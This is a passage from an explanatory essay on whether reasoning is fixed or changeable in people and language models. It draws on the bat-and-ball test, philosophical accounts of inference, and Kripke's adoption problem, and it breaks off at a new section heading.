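# Whether reasoning is fixed or can be changed, in people and in AI

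## What it means for reasoning to be fixed or changeable

Reasoning is drawing a conclusion from thoughts or statements that are supposed to support it, often over several steps. A single step, from premises to a conclusion, is an inference. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how far reasoning is built into a thinker and how far argument, practice or training can change it. The disagreement now extends to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of it is about facts, but much of it arises because people use "reasoning" and "fixed" in different senses. A short arithmetic puzzle illustrates these differences.

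Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, used this problem as the first item of a three-question test. Together, a bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the price of the bat is $1.00 higher than that of the ball. What does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind almost at once, but it is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

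Suppose a student answers 10 cents, a teacher explains the solution, and a week later the student gets a similar puzzle right, as people often do after such a lesson. Something in the student's reasoning has changed, and it could be any of at least four things.

### Four things that could be fixed

The student's standards, meaning what the student counts as a good answer, probably didn't change. The student agreed all along that the prices must add up to $1.10 and differ by $1.00, and the explanation works only because of that agreement. The student's capacity, meaning what the student is able to work out at all, probably didn't change either, since the problem needs only primary-school arithmetic and Frederick calls the solution "easily understood when explained".

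The method the student applies is a better candidate for what changed. Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* discusses a large 2023 follow-up by Andrew Meyer and Frederick, in which most people seemed to reach 10 cents by just subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. The lesson may have replaced that subtraction with an equation. Or the student may have always known how to check an answer and has now formed the habit of doing it at the right moment.

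Frederick's original evidence points to habit for many people. In the margins of the test papers, people had often crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents, and never the other way around. Nearly everyone who avoided 10 cents also got the right answer, so Frederick took catching the error to be practically the same as solving the problem. Still, the abstract describes the test as a measure of the "ability or disposition" to reflect, and a person can lack either one. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* adds that the test also requires some skill with numbers, so a low score may come from weak arithmetic in someone who did stop to check.

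In the 2023 follow-up, Meyer and Frederick distinguished these people by how they respond to hints, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023). The "reflective" solve the problem at the first try. The "careless" answer 10 but correct themselves when told that 10 is wrong, so they had the capacity but lacked the habit. The "hopeless" still fail after being told. Meyer and Frederick describe this last group as "unable or unwilling", which doesn't separate a lack of capacity from a lack of effort. In one version, with the prices scaled up to $110 and $100, the page stated that the answer was $5 and asked people to enter the number 5, yet 23% still got it wrong, which a lack of algebra can't explain. The post suggests running the experiment with money at stake, in case some people were joking.

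### Four means of change

A part of reasoning that resists one kind of influence may change under another. Reasons change a thinker who accepts them and thinks or acts differently as a result. Practice works through repetition, without new instruction. Training adds something from outside, such as demonstrations, corrections or rewards. Tools and surroundings change what the thinker has to work with, but may leave the thinker unchanged.

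Practice and training are easy to run together, and the bat-and-ball test shows why they should stay apart. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, followed 14,053 online workers who took the test up to 25 times. They gained on average 0.024 correct items per exposure, or roughly one more right answer for every forty sittings, and the whole gain came from a minority who kept spending time on the questions. Surroundings can do far more, even when they amount to nothing but wording. A banana and a bagel cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The puzzle has the same structure, but Frederick found that people miss it far less often, presumably because no tempting answer presents itself. (The bagel costs 12 cents.)

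The table pairs each part of reasoning with each means of changing it. Each cell describes what a change would look like if it happened, though in several cases it is disputed whether it does.

| | Reasons | Practice | Training | Tools or surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standards** (what counts as good reasoning) | An argument persuades someone to accept or drop a rule of logic | Long use makes a rule seem beyond question | A course instils a new test of correctness | Textbooks and examiners settle which answers pass |
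| **Capacity** (what the thinker can work out at all) | Hard to picture: no argument enlarges memory | Years of mental arithmetic make longer sums manageable | Algebra lessons bring new problems within reach | Pencil and paper keep track of steps that memory loses |
| **Procedures** (the methods in use) | Seeing that 10 cents gives $1.20 prompts a new method | Setting up the equation becomes quick | A teacher demonstrates the equation and marks attempts | A calculator replaces mental subtraction |
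| **Habit** (using a method at the right moment) | Learning that first answers often mislead persuades someone to check | Checking becomes routine | Rewards go to people who check | A printed hint to consider $5 prompts a check |

These categories overlap somewhat. Algebra is a procedure, but learning it also widens what a person can do. An ordinary lesson also combines several means of change, since the teacher gives a reason (the total would be $1.20), a demonstration, and some exercises. When a lesson works, only a further experiment can show which of these was responsible.

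### Senses of "intrinsic"

Calling a part of reasoning intrinsic means that it belongs to the thinker's constitution, and so can't be changed by the means under discussion. But "constitution" has at least four readings. A feature may be essential, so that nothing could think without it. It may be part of the thinker's architecture. It may be innate, meaning present without any learning. Or it may merely last a lifetime. None of these can be safely inferred from another, though it is especially tempting to assume that a built-in feature is innate.

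In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define the architectural reading. A rule is built into a system's architecture if and only if, other things being equal, the system produces a representation that fits the rule's "then" part whenever it has one that fits the "if" part. The system need not represent the rule or look it up, and the definition does not specify where the rule came from. The "other things being equal" condition allows a memory limit or a neurological fault to block the step, but not a conflicting belief or desire.

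Reading plausibly follows a rule that people learn and that then runs in this way. A fluent reader who sees the made-up word "blick" knows at once how it sounds, even if they don't want to read it. But nobody is born able to read, a stroke can destroy the skill in middle age, and people who never learned to read can think. So a rule can be built in without being innate, lifelong or essential to thought.

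Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a machine example in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network on which most language models run, to trace the values of variables through short symbolic programs, where a variable may point to another variable that points to a number. The network began with shallow tricks tied to particular contents and ended with a general mechanism that worked whatever the variables and values were. Millière and Buckner leave open whether the mechanism is as robust as a built-in logical rule would have to be. Engineers use "architecture" more narrowly, to mean how a network's layers connect, so nothing a network learns is part of its architecture in that sense. Two people who agree on every fact about this network can therefore still disagree about whether its rule is architectural, because they use the word differently.

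Something can also be fixed in one of the other senses without being fixed in the rest. Infants stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes this to show that they already know something about gravity. Even if they were born knowing it, the knowledge might be a stored belief that serves as a premise, rather than part of the architecture. A childhood on a space station might erase it, and a creature that never had it could still think about other things. People's knowledge of their own names, by contrast, lasts nearly a lifetime, although they learn it, store it as a plain fact and could think without it.

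To illustrate the essential sense, suppose that anything that thinks must have some beliefs. Beliefs are not rules of an architecture, and they may all come from experience. An illness that wiped them out would end a person's thinking, perhaps years before the person died. So experiments with newborns cannot settle whether logic is essential to thought, and a philosophical argument that every thinker must follow some rule would not show that people follow it without schooling.

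### Competence and performance

Much of the case for fixed reasoning rests on a distinction from linguistics. Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a person's knowledge of their language, from performance, the use of language in concrete situations, including false starts and changes of plan. In Firestone's example, a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Applied to reasoning, competence is what a system can do in principle, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. On this view, the careless answer of 10 cents is a failure of performance.

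The distinction is useful but a little dangerous, because it can protect almost any claim about what people really know from contrary evidence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that a mind may have a rule built in even if the rule describes only a small percentage of the steps the mind is disposed to take. On that view, a count of errors alone can't show that the rule is absent. But they limit performance errors to those with a cause that investigators can look for, either another system interrupting the first one's normal working or a lower-level problem such as brain damage.

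The best way to test whether a failure comes from missing competence is to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the failure persists. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be the reason. Firestone recounts that researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Since signing doesn't require a vocal tract, missing competence became the more likely explanation. Meyer and Frederick's hints provide a similar test for the bat-and-ball problem.

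Good test scores can also mislead. Millière and Buckner point out that a language model may answer questions correctly because similar ones appeared in its training text, or because a superficial pattern happens to go with the right answers. If the model then fails when the questions are changed trivially, its score was weak evidence of competence.

### Logic as a theory and logic as a practice

Someone can hold one standard of reasoning and reason by another, and logicians have long had names for this distinction. *On Teaching Logic* (Geach, 1979) reports that medieval writers separated *logica docens*, the construction of logical theory, from *logica utens*, the practice of thinking logically about one subject or another. *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil, 2025) gives a modern version, in which the docens is the explicit system taught in logic class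 and the utens is the logic people use when they reason.

Two short arguments show the difference.

- If it is raining, the streets are wet. It is raining. So the streets are wet.
- If it is raining, the streets are wet. The streets are wet. So it is raining.

The argument from rain to wet streets is an instance of *modus ponens*: from "if *p* then *q*" and *p*, conclude *q*. It is valid, which Evans's *Deductive Reasoning* defines as meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. The argument from wet streets to rain commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, the "then" part of the conditional. It is invalid because both premises could be true and the conclusion false if a water main burst on a dry day. A logic teacher who can explain this fallacy may still commit it in a hurry, with a sound docens and a faulty utens. A child can use modus ponens without ever having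 heard of it.

Some inferences that look like the fallacy are sound. "If you wash the car, I'll give you ten dollars" usually conveys "and otherwise I won't", and on that reading, it follows that if the listener was paid, the car was washed.

Adults seem to handle the two patterns differently without noticing. Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues (2012) report that modus ponens can run automatically and unconsciously. As Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe the experiment, people saw a conditional for two and a half seconds and then a second premise for 50 milliseconds, hidden between masking images. Seeing *p* as the hidden premise made *q* easier to process, but seeing *q* did not make *p* easier to process. This is decent evidence that modus ponens is part of the architecture of adult minds, though it doesn't show whether people are born with it.

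*Revising logic* (2014) argues that people choose a logical theory rationally, much as they choose other theories, and can then bring their practice into line with it. The chapter distinguishes both theory and practice from *logica ens*, which is validity itself, and holds that whether validity can change depends on what it is. The "standards" in the table are therefore ambiguous. They could be a student's view of what follows from what, which a teacher may well change, or they could be what actually follows, and whether anyone could change that is a separate question. Fairbank and Hlobil describe a further dispute about the step from theory to practice, in which critics doubt that accepting a basic rule could ever cause a person to start using it.

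### What can change in a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce a measure of error. In the first stage, as Millière and Buckner explain, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a collection of text and code that often contains trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions. Post-training covers all the changes developers make to the weights after that. Typically they train the model on examples of prompts with good responses, and then on people's rankings of its answers.

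Post-training also teaches the most advanced models to write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. Each piece of the trace becomes input for the next, somewhat like the steps a person writes down when doing a sum, so the model can solve multi-step problems that it couldn't solve in a single pass through the network. Millière and Buckner warn against taking the trace at face value, because its logical validity can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct.

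In-context learning does not change a model's weights. If a prompt contains three solved puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, followed by an unsolved one, the model may solve it by the same method. The effect does not carry over to a new conversation without the examples.

"Fixed" can therefore mean something more definite for a model than for a person, which is that its weights stay the same. Pretraining and post-training both count as training in the table's sense. Worked examples in a prompt are part of the surroundings. An argument in a prompt counts as a reason if models can respond to reasons, and as part of the surroundings if they can't. Practice alone has no real counterpart. A model that has answered the bat-and-ball puzzle a million times has the same weights as when it started, unless its developers feed those answers back into training. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training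 that rewards some answers over others, does feed a model's attempts back into training. A grader scores each attempt, and the weights are adjusted based on the score.

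## What makes a step in thought an inference

One thought often leads to another without any reasoning. Broome's *Responses* (2016) describes someone who notices the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop and then remembers, for the first time in years, that a building once stood there. Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) describes someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained in the night, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses shoes accordingly. In both cases beliefs cause a further belief, but only the second person has made an inference.

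Philosophers disagree about what makes a step in thought an inference, and their answers affect what it would take to change how someone reasons. If an inference is an action, reasons might persuade a thinker to infer differently. But if it is the working of a built-in rule, persuasion may change the thinker's beliefs without changing the rule.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

According to Boghossian's taking condition, an inference necessarily involves "the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion", and the thinker draws the conclusion because he takes the premises to support it. Hlobil quotes the condition in full in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*.

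In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) defends the condition by asking why anyone assessing beliefs should care about inference. In inferring, a person makes the premises their reason for the conclusion. Other people can then judge the reason good or bad and hold the person responsible for reasoning well or badly. Digestion can also go well or badly, but people are at most indirectly responsible for it, because they don't control it. So inferring has to be something a person does and could have done differently.

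On this view, Boghossian rules out non-human animals, the unconscious computations that produce three-dimensional vision, and machines, since people blame a machine's designers, builders or users instead. Children qualify because they understand "so" early and adults tell them not to jump to conclusions.

The person choosing shoes doesn't seem to think anything as elaborate as "my premises support my conclusion". Boghossian replies that people usually take their premises to support their conclusion tacitly. Similarly, people learn the steps for unlocking a phone explicitly, then follow them without thinking about them, and recall them only when something goes wrong. As evidence, Boghossian points out that "so" or "therefore" always fits before the conclusion, however quick the inference was. That is decent evidence that adults would endorse the step if asked, but weaker evidence that their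 endorsement caused the step.

A more serious objection is that taking seems to lead to a regress. Suppose taking is a belief that if these premises are true, the streets are wet. That belief looks like one more premise, so the thinker must infer from it too, which requires another taking, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll published the original version of this regress in 1895. Boghossian sees a problem both in how the thinker reaches the taking state and in how they apply it. If they reached it by inference, that inference required another taking. And if its content is general, they seem to need a further inference to apply it to the case at hand.

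Boghossian replies that thinkers get into the state, in basic cases, through intuition. A thinker simply has the vivid impression that whenever the premises of a modus ponens argument are true, the conclusion must be true. To explain how the state then produces a conclusion, Boghossian compares it to a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. The intention is general and conditional, yet the player acts on it without inferring anything. The comparison helps, but part of the problem recurs, because something has to get the player from the intention and the sight of the ball to a backhand. If a causal mechanism can do that, it isn't obvious why a similar mechanism couldn't get a thinker from premises to a conclusion without any taking.

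Others modify the condition or abandon it. *Inference and the taking condition* treats taking as an aspect of believing, so there is no extra belief to start a regress. Wright (2012) would drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, accepts that takings may be coherent but argues that they can't plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily think they have gained by inference. Hlobil starts from the observation that nobody can sensibly draw a conclusion while judging that the inference is bad. Any account of inference has to explain why, whether or not it includes a separate state of taking.

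### Following a rule

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, thinks the taking condition, if true, should be a result of a theory rather than its starting point. For him, reasoning is an activity in which a person follows a rule to operate on the contents of attitudes such as beliefs and intentions.

In reasoning, the kind of attitude matters as well as its content. Someone who intends to raise money for famine relief may reason their way to an intention to run a sponsored marathon, but someone who merely believes that they will raise the money normally can't. Broome argues that a belief linking raising the money to running the marathon couldn't explain this difference, because it could lead to a prediction about running just as well as to an intention to run.

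Following a rule means acting on a disposition to respond in a certain way and to have that response seem right. Seeming right involves recognising that the answer could be wrong and that checking might overturn it; it isn't a feeling. Someone who knows their tables answers "54" to nine sixes at once, but could check by taking 6 from 60. By contrast, a person who picks 125 when asked for a random number has nothing to check.

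Broome also has to distinguish seeming right from being right, because otherwise there would be no standard to follow. He says the right answer, by a person's own rule, is the one they would keep reaching if they repeated the process several times. So a pupil who steadily answers "1,004" to "1,000 + 2" is following a rule that differs from the teacher's.

The regress never starts, because a disposition isn't a premise. Broome accepts that the disposition may be an implicit belief that the premises imply the conclusion, but he denies that the belief is what makes the process reasoning. Similarly, human beings are bipeds, and being human is essential to having the right to vote, but having two legs is not.

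### Rules built into the architecture

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum remove the need for the thinker to do, notice or endorse anything. They call the basic unit of inference a bare inferential transition. A move from mental state A to mental state B is one if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B are both discursive, meaning that they have parts in the way a sentence does.
2. Some rule is built into the architecture, and A fits the rule's "if" part, and B its "then" part, in virtue of their constituent structure (with logical words such as "if" and "not" counting as well).
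3. No intervening factor is responsible for the move from A to B.

A sentence has a correct way of dividing into parts, whereas any piece of a picture of a banana still depicts some piece of the scene. A discursive thought is structured like a sentence, and rules of inference apply to it because of that structure. If a mind has the rule "if X is an adjective-noun, X is a noun", then "Bertha is a brown cow" will produce "Bertha is a cow". This rule would go wrong with a toy cow, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether the mind's logic is a good one.

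For a step in thought to be an inference, the rule it follows has to be logical in form. A mind that moved from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" as a fixed routine would be following a rule about rain, so the step wouldn't be an inference. Likewise, people infer that apples are coloured from the fact that they are red only if they also use the thought that red things are coloured. They can then reach the conclusion by modus ponens.

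A mind can have such a rule but rarely show it. Similarly, people with Broca's aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, can know a language but be unable to produce sentences in it.

A step in thought can also be regular without being an inference. Suppose someone eats a banana every morning and spends each evening thinking about breakfast. Eventually the thought "I will eat a banana tomorrow" may bring up "I will eat something yellow tomorrow" through repetition alone. The step is dependable and never leads from truth to falsehood as long as bananas are yellow, but the structure of the thoughts plays no part in causing it. So a record of someone's answers is only indirect evidence about their rules, and it needs support from experiments on what produces the answers.

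Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment by Handley, Newstead and Trippas (2011). People read modus ponens arguments and judged either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. The judgments about logic were quicker and more accurate. When a valid argument had an absurd conclusion, such as that a feather is heavy, the conflict impaired judgments of believability but hardly affected judgments of logic. This makes it hard to maintain that only slow reflection counts as inference. Boghossian doesn't maintain this, however, and could say that people quickly and tacitly take the premises to support the conclusion.

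Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum still give endorsement a role. They imagine a logician who argues that modus ponens is invalid but has the rule built into her mind. She keeps drawing conclusions by it, even though she rejects the step whenever she considers it. Most people who make the same step would also be disposed to think "*p*, therefore *q*", which makes their step a "rich" inferential transition. On this view, Boghossian's condition describes a real psychological state, but inference can occur without it.

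### Lions, fallacies and stray memories

In *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds* (2019), Cameron Buckner requires even less for a step in thought to count as an inference. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager recount his main example in *How LLMs Might Think* (2026). Lions don't typically hunt giraffes, which kick, but one population has learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness there judges whether a giraffe is deadly or prey by how closely the scene resembles others she has known. For Buckner, this flexible categorisation by similarity is already inference, and inference is a rarefied form of association.

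Boghossian would disagree, since it is hard to see the lioness as able to do otherwise in the sense that responsibility requires. He discusses a similar case, the piping plover, a bird that feigns a broken wing to lure predators from its nest but stops doing so for an animal that proves harmless. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird's representations interact on the basis of their content. Boghossian objects that merely associated thoughts can interact that way too. A depressive who always follows "I am having so much fun" with "But there is so much suffering in the world" connects two thoughts by their content, but the fun isn't a reason to believe in the suffering. This objection works against Kornblith's definition but is less effective against Buckner, because the depressive's gloom comes up regardless of circumstances, while the lioness's judgment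 depends on them.

On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, whether the lioness makes an inference depends on whether she has thoughts with sentence-like parts and a logical rule that operates on them, which nobody can tell from watching her hunt. On Broome's account, it would depend on whether she can treat a choice as open to correction. Broome doesn't require concepts such as "reason" or "rationality", which young children lack although they can reason about means and ends. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, similarly outlines an unreflective kind of taking that could apply to animals. *Rethinking Inference* goes further and denies that inference depends on language, citing the success of several species in nonverbal reasoning tasks. These successes are good evidence of flexible behaviour, but the four accounts disagree about whether flexible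 behaviour is enough for inference.

These accounts can all treat a careless fallacy as an inference, but they explain it differently. Suppose someone sees wet streets, remembers that rain wets streets, and concludes that it rained, forgetting about burst water mains. Boghossian can call this a bad inference because the person wrongly took the premises to support the conclusion. Gottlieb and colleagues compare it to seeing a straight stick as bent, which is still seeing. Broome distinguishes following a good rule incorrectly from following a bad rule correctly, but counts both as reasoning as long as the step seems right to the person. Buckner's lioness may misjudge the depth of the sand and get kicked in the head, but she has still categorised the scene.

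On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, whether affirming the consequent counts as an inference depends on what caused the mistake. If wet streets just bring rain to mind, the person has made an association, not an inference. If something interfered with their use of a sound rule, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the result a "misinference", but it fails the third of their own conditions for inference. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that the three conditions also allow a mind to have affirming the consequent built in, in which case the step would be a normal inference and not a slip. It is a little odd that much of what people call bad reasoning might not be inference, but the distinctions are still useful because a teacher would have to treat the three cases differently.

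On most of the accounts, the memory of the building on the hilltop is clearly not an inference. The sunset doesn't support the memory, checking would make no sense, and no logical rule connects the thoughts. Buckner can't exclude it just because it is an association. He could say that the memory doesn't classify the present scene as anything, but this makes the boundary of inference a matter of degree. The Brains Blog's *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* accepts this and describes a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inferences in language.

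### Telling inferences from associations by what changes them

Mandelbaum's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates a practical test for inference with lutefisk, a Nordic dish of dried fish treated with lye. Someone eats lutefisk and vomits, and from then on its smell makes them feel sick. The smell still makes them feel sick after they learn that the cause was poison on the fish, not the lutefisk itself. By contrast, people who learned that an elaborate prank had fooled them and that bananas are really red would stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana.

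Extinction and counterconditioning can change associations. Extinction repeatedly presents one of two associated things without the other. For example, a dog that salivates at a bell gradually stops if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes. Counterconditioning attaches the opposite value to something, as when a shock collar makes a dog dislike leaving the yard. Gottlieb and colleagues, who also apply this test to language models, count a transition between thoughts as associative if extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it and rational intervention can't. The change must be direct because brain damage can disrupt any transition, whether or not it is associative.

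Lutefisk is a slightly awkward example. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum list taste aversions among the innate links that gave associationism its first experimental counterexamples, and they hold that a link which neither method can change isn't an association. So if the news about the poison doesn't remove the nausea, that is only half the evidence that the link is an association. The other half would be that the nausea fades after many helpings of harmless lutefisk. Extinction alone may not be a fair test, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Associationist Theories of Thought* report that it isn't very effective on learned likes and dislikes.

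Stubborn beliefs are harder to explain. In an example from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, Marcus endures brutal hazing to join a fraternity and ends up liking it more than Trevor likes a similar one he joined without hazing. Evidence that the fraternity is mediocre might well leave Marcus unmoved. Association doesn't explain his attitude, because it would link the fraternity with misery and make him like it less. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain it as an unconscious inference. Marcus believes that he isn't stupid and that only a stupid person would suffer so much for a mediocre group, so he concludes that the group must be excellent. They cite an experiment by Glass (1964) in which the effect disappeared in people whose self-esteem had been lowered, as expected if they no longer held the premise that they weren't stupid.

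A belief can therefore resist good evidence and still respond to the thinker's other beliefs. This answers the most obvious counterexamples to the test but makes it harder to apply, because when persuasion fails, the persuader may not have found the premise that matters. Failure to persuade is weak evidence of association unless extinction or counterconditioning then succeeds. The test can't classify a belief that none of these methods changes.

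The test also gives no evidence that reasons can change a rule of inference, and this limit matters more for whether reasoning is fixed. Discovering that bananas are red removes the premise "bananas are yellow" but leaves modus ponens as it was. The logician who rejects modus ponens keeps inferring by it. So when reasons change an inference, they usually do so by changing its premises.

### What each account leaves open to change

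On Boghossian's account, people control their inferences and can withhold a conclusion when they see it lacks support. The basic takings underlying those inferences are less accessible because they can come only from intuition, not from testimony or inference. A teacher therefore can't give a student a basic taking by assuring them that a rule is valid.

Broome gives education a larger role, since drilling in arithmetic tables gives people new dispositions to follow rules. People can also choose which of their rules to follow, much as they choose between walking and running. But some rule-following must happen "blindly", without any reasoning behind it, because otherwise reasoning could never begin.

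On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a contrary belief can't block a built-in rule, although the rule itself may have been learned. But some mental processes must be innate, according to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because learning itself requires a process. Buckner's account puts the fewest limits on what practice can change, since each new hunt can alter the lioness's categories without any argument.

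These accounts mostly look for one thing that makes a step an inference. In *The Reasoning Error About Reasoning*, Wu (2026) proposes instead that different kinds of reasoning place different demands on the system that represents the premises. One such demand is operability, which means that the system can access parts of a representation separately, for instance to replace "dogs" with "cats" in "all dogs are mammals". Consistency means that "mammal" keeps its meaning from one step to the next. Structural preservation means that the inference preserves relations, so that "all A are B" and "all B are C" yield "all A are C". Compositionality means that the arrangement of parts affects the meaning, so that a cat chasing a dog differs from a dog chasing a cat.

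| Core form of reasoning | Operability | Consistency | Structural preservation | Compositionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (from cases to a generalisation) | Minimal | Not strict | Not strict | Not strict |
| Analogy | Needed | Not strict | Partial | Not strict |
| Cause and effect | Needed | Needed | Partial | Not strict |
| Deduction | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Formal logic also needs explicit rules that people can inspect. Wu draws the main boundary between causal reasoning and deduction, and holds that associative, probabilistic representations are enough for causal reasoning and anything simpler. If Wu is right, Buckner's lioness could be reasoning without having what modus ponens requires, and the two sides would partly be describing different kinds of reasoning.

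Wu argues that enlarging a statistical system can't by itself take it across the boundary. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of five steps is right about 77% of the time and a chain of twenty about 36%. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if nobody checks the steps, and checking is central to reasoning as Broome describes it. Wu also defines the necessary "structural reorganization" by its results, so any learning process that gives a system all four properties counts, including reinforcement learning. This makes the claim about enlargement close to true by definition. What deduction requires may therefore be fixed, even though training can change whether a given system meets those requirements.

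## Whether a basic rule of logic can be adopted

Reasons can change what a person concludes by changing the premises. It is less clear that they can change the rules the person uses to get from premises to conclusions. Saul Kripke argued in 1974 that nobody could begin to infer by one of the most basic rules of logic just because a teacher had convinced them it was correct. The argument goes back to a comic dialogue by Lewis Carroll.

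### Achilles and the Tortoise

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise has Achilles write down a short argument from Euclid's geometry:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that Z follows from them, and it challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in the notebook with the other premises. He says Z now follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise points out that this is another "if" statement, which a person might also fail to see. So Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He then needs E, and some months later he is still writing,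 with a thousand and one steps by the Tortoise's count.

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise grants every premise that Achilles proposes but never draws the conclusion. Adding premises doesn't help, because the Tortoise would still have to draw the conclusion from them. So a premise stating a rule of inference can't do what the rule itself does in an argument. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note in their introduction to the piece that it drew no response in Carroll's lifetime, although it is now a classic.

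W. V. Quine used the regress in his essay "Truth by Convention" to argue against the view, held by some philosophers, that logical truths are conventions. On this view, people decide to count "if it is raining, it is raining" as true whatever they observe, which would explain why nobody needs to look outside to check it. But there are infinitely many logical truths, so the conventions would have to be general, for example that every statement of the form "if *p*, then *p*" is true. Applying that convention to the statement about rain takes an inference. As Quine put it, "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions" (quoted in Cohnitz and Nicolai 2021, *How to adopt a logic*). Quine considered whether people might adopt conventions through their behaviour and put them into words later. He thought this possible, but he didn't see what the word "convention" would then explain.

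### Kripke's dilemma

Quine later held that logic belongs to the same web of belief as physics and that experience could lead people to revise any part of it. His example was a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of excluded middle, the principle that either a statement or its negation is true. In 1968 Hilary Putnam proposed giving up a distributive law for quantum mechanics. This law lets people infer "Ann is in Paris and asleep, or in Paris and awake" from "Ann is in Paris, and she is asleep or awake". Putnam thought it fails for some statements about quantum phenomena.

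Kripke (2024), in *The Question of Logic*, the published version of a 1974 lecture, argues that nobody can adopt a logic as they would a scientific theory. Quine had objected that conventions are useless to anyone who can't already draw inferences from them. Kripke applies the same objection to hypotheses, because even if the laws of logic are hypotheses, people still need logic to work out what follows from them.

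Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, named this the adoption problem and stated it as a dilemma. Someone who already infers by a basic rule has no need to adopt it, and accepting it won't enable someone who doesn't to start.

In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, Birman (2023) describes adopting a logical principle as a process with two phases, in which a person accepts the principle and then, because they accepted it, develops a practice of inferring by it. According to Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, Birman also requires the acceptance to be the person's "sole reason and explanation" for the new practice. This excludes practices that come from training or a lucky accident, such as when a student accepts a rule but starts inferring by it only because of a fall.

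### Harry and the raven

The standard example uses universal instantiation, the rule for inferring "this raven is black" from "all ravens are black" and "this is a raven". Birman's character Harry has never made an inference of this kind. He believes that all ravens are black and knows there is a raven in a closed box, but when someone asks what colour it is, he has no idea. A friend tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. Harry trusts the friend and believes this, but he still doesn't know what colour the raven is.

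To use what the friend told him, Harry would have to reason roughly as follows, in steps adapted from *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show* (Fiore, 2022).

1. Anyone who accepts a universal statement should accept each of its instances.
2. So if I accept "All ravens are black", I should accept each of its instances.
3. I do accept "All ravens are black".
4. So I should accept each of its instances.
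5. So if "This raven is black" is one of its instances, I should accept it.
6. It is one of its instances.
7. So I should accept "This raven is black".

Harry can't get to step 2 because it requires applying a statement about all universal statements to one of them, and he doesn't make that kind of inference. If someone helped him reach step 2, he would get stuck again at step 5. Fiore grants that Harry can recognise a universal statement and tell which statements are its instances, so his problem isn't a failure to understand the grammar.

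Modus ponens raises the same difficulty. Suppose someone can apply general statements to cases but has never used modus ponens. She accepts "it is night" and "if it is night, it is dark". A friend tells her that if she accepts a statement and a conditional that begins with it, she should accept the rest of the conditional. She works out that if she accepts these two sentences, she should accept "it is dark". She does accept them, but she would need modus ponens to conclude that she should accept "it is dark".

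As Fairbank and Hlobil explain, the point is that no argument leads from what Harry accepts to the conclusion using only rules he already has. This is not a prediction about what people would do in an experiment. A psychologist might find that hearing the principle somehow causes people to start inferring by it, but Kripke's defenders would then ask why that change is any more rational than one caused by a blow to the head.

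### Why these rules

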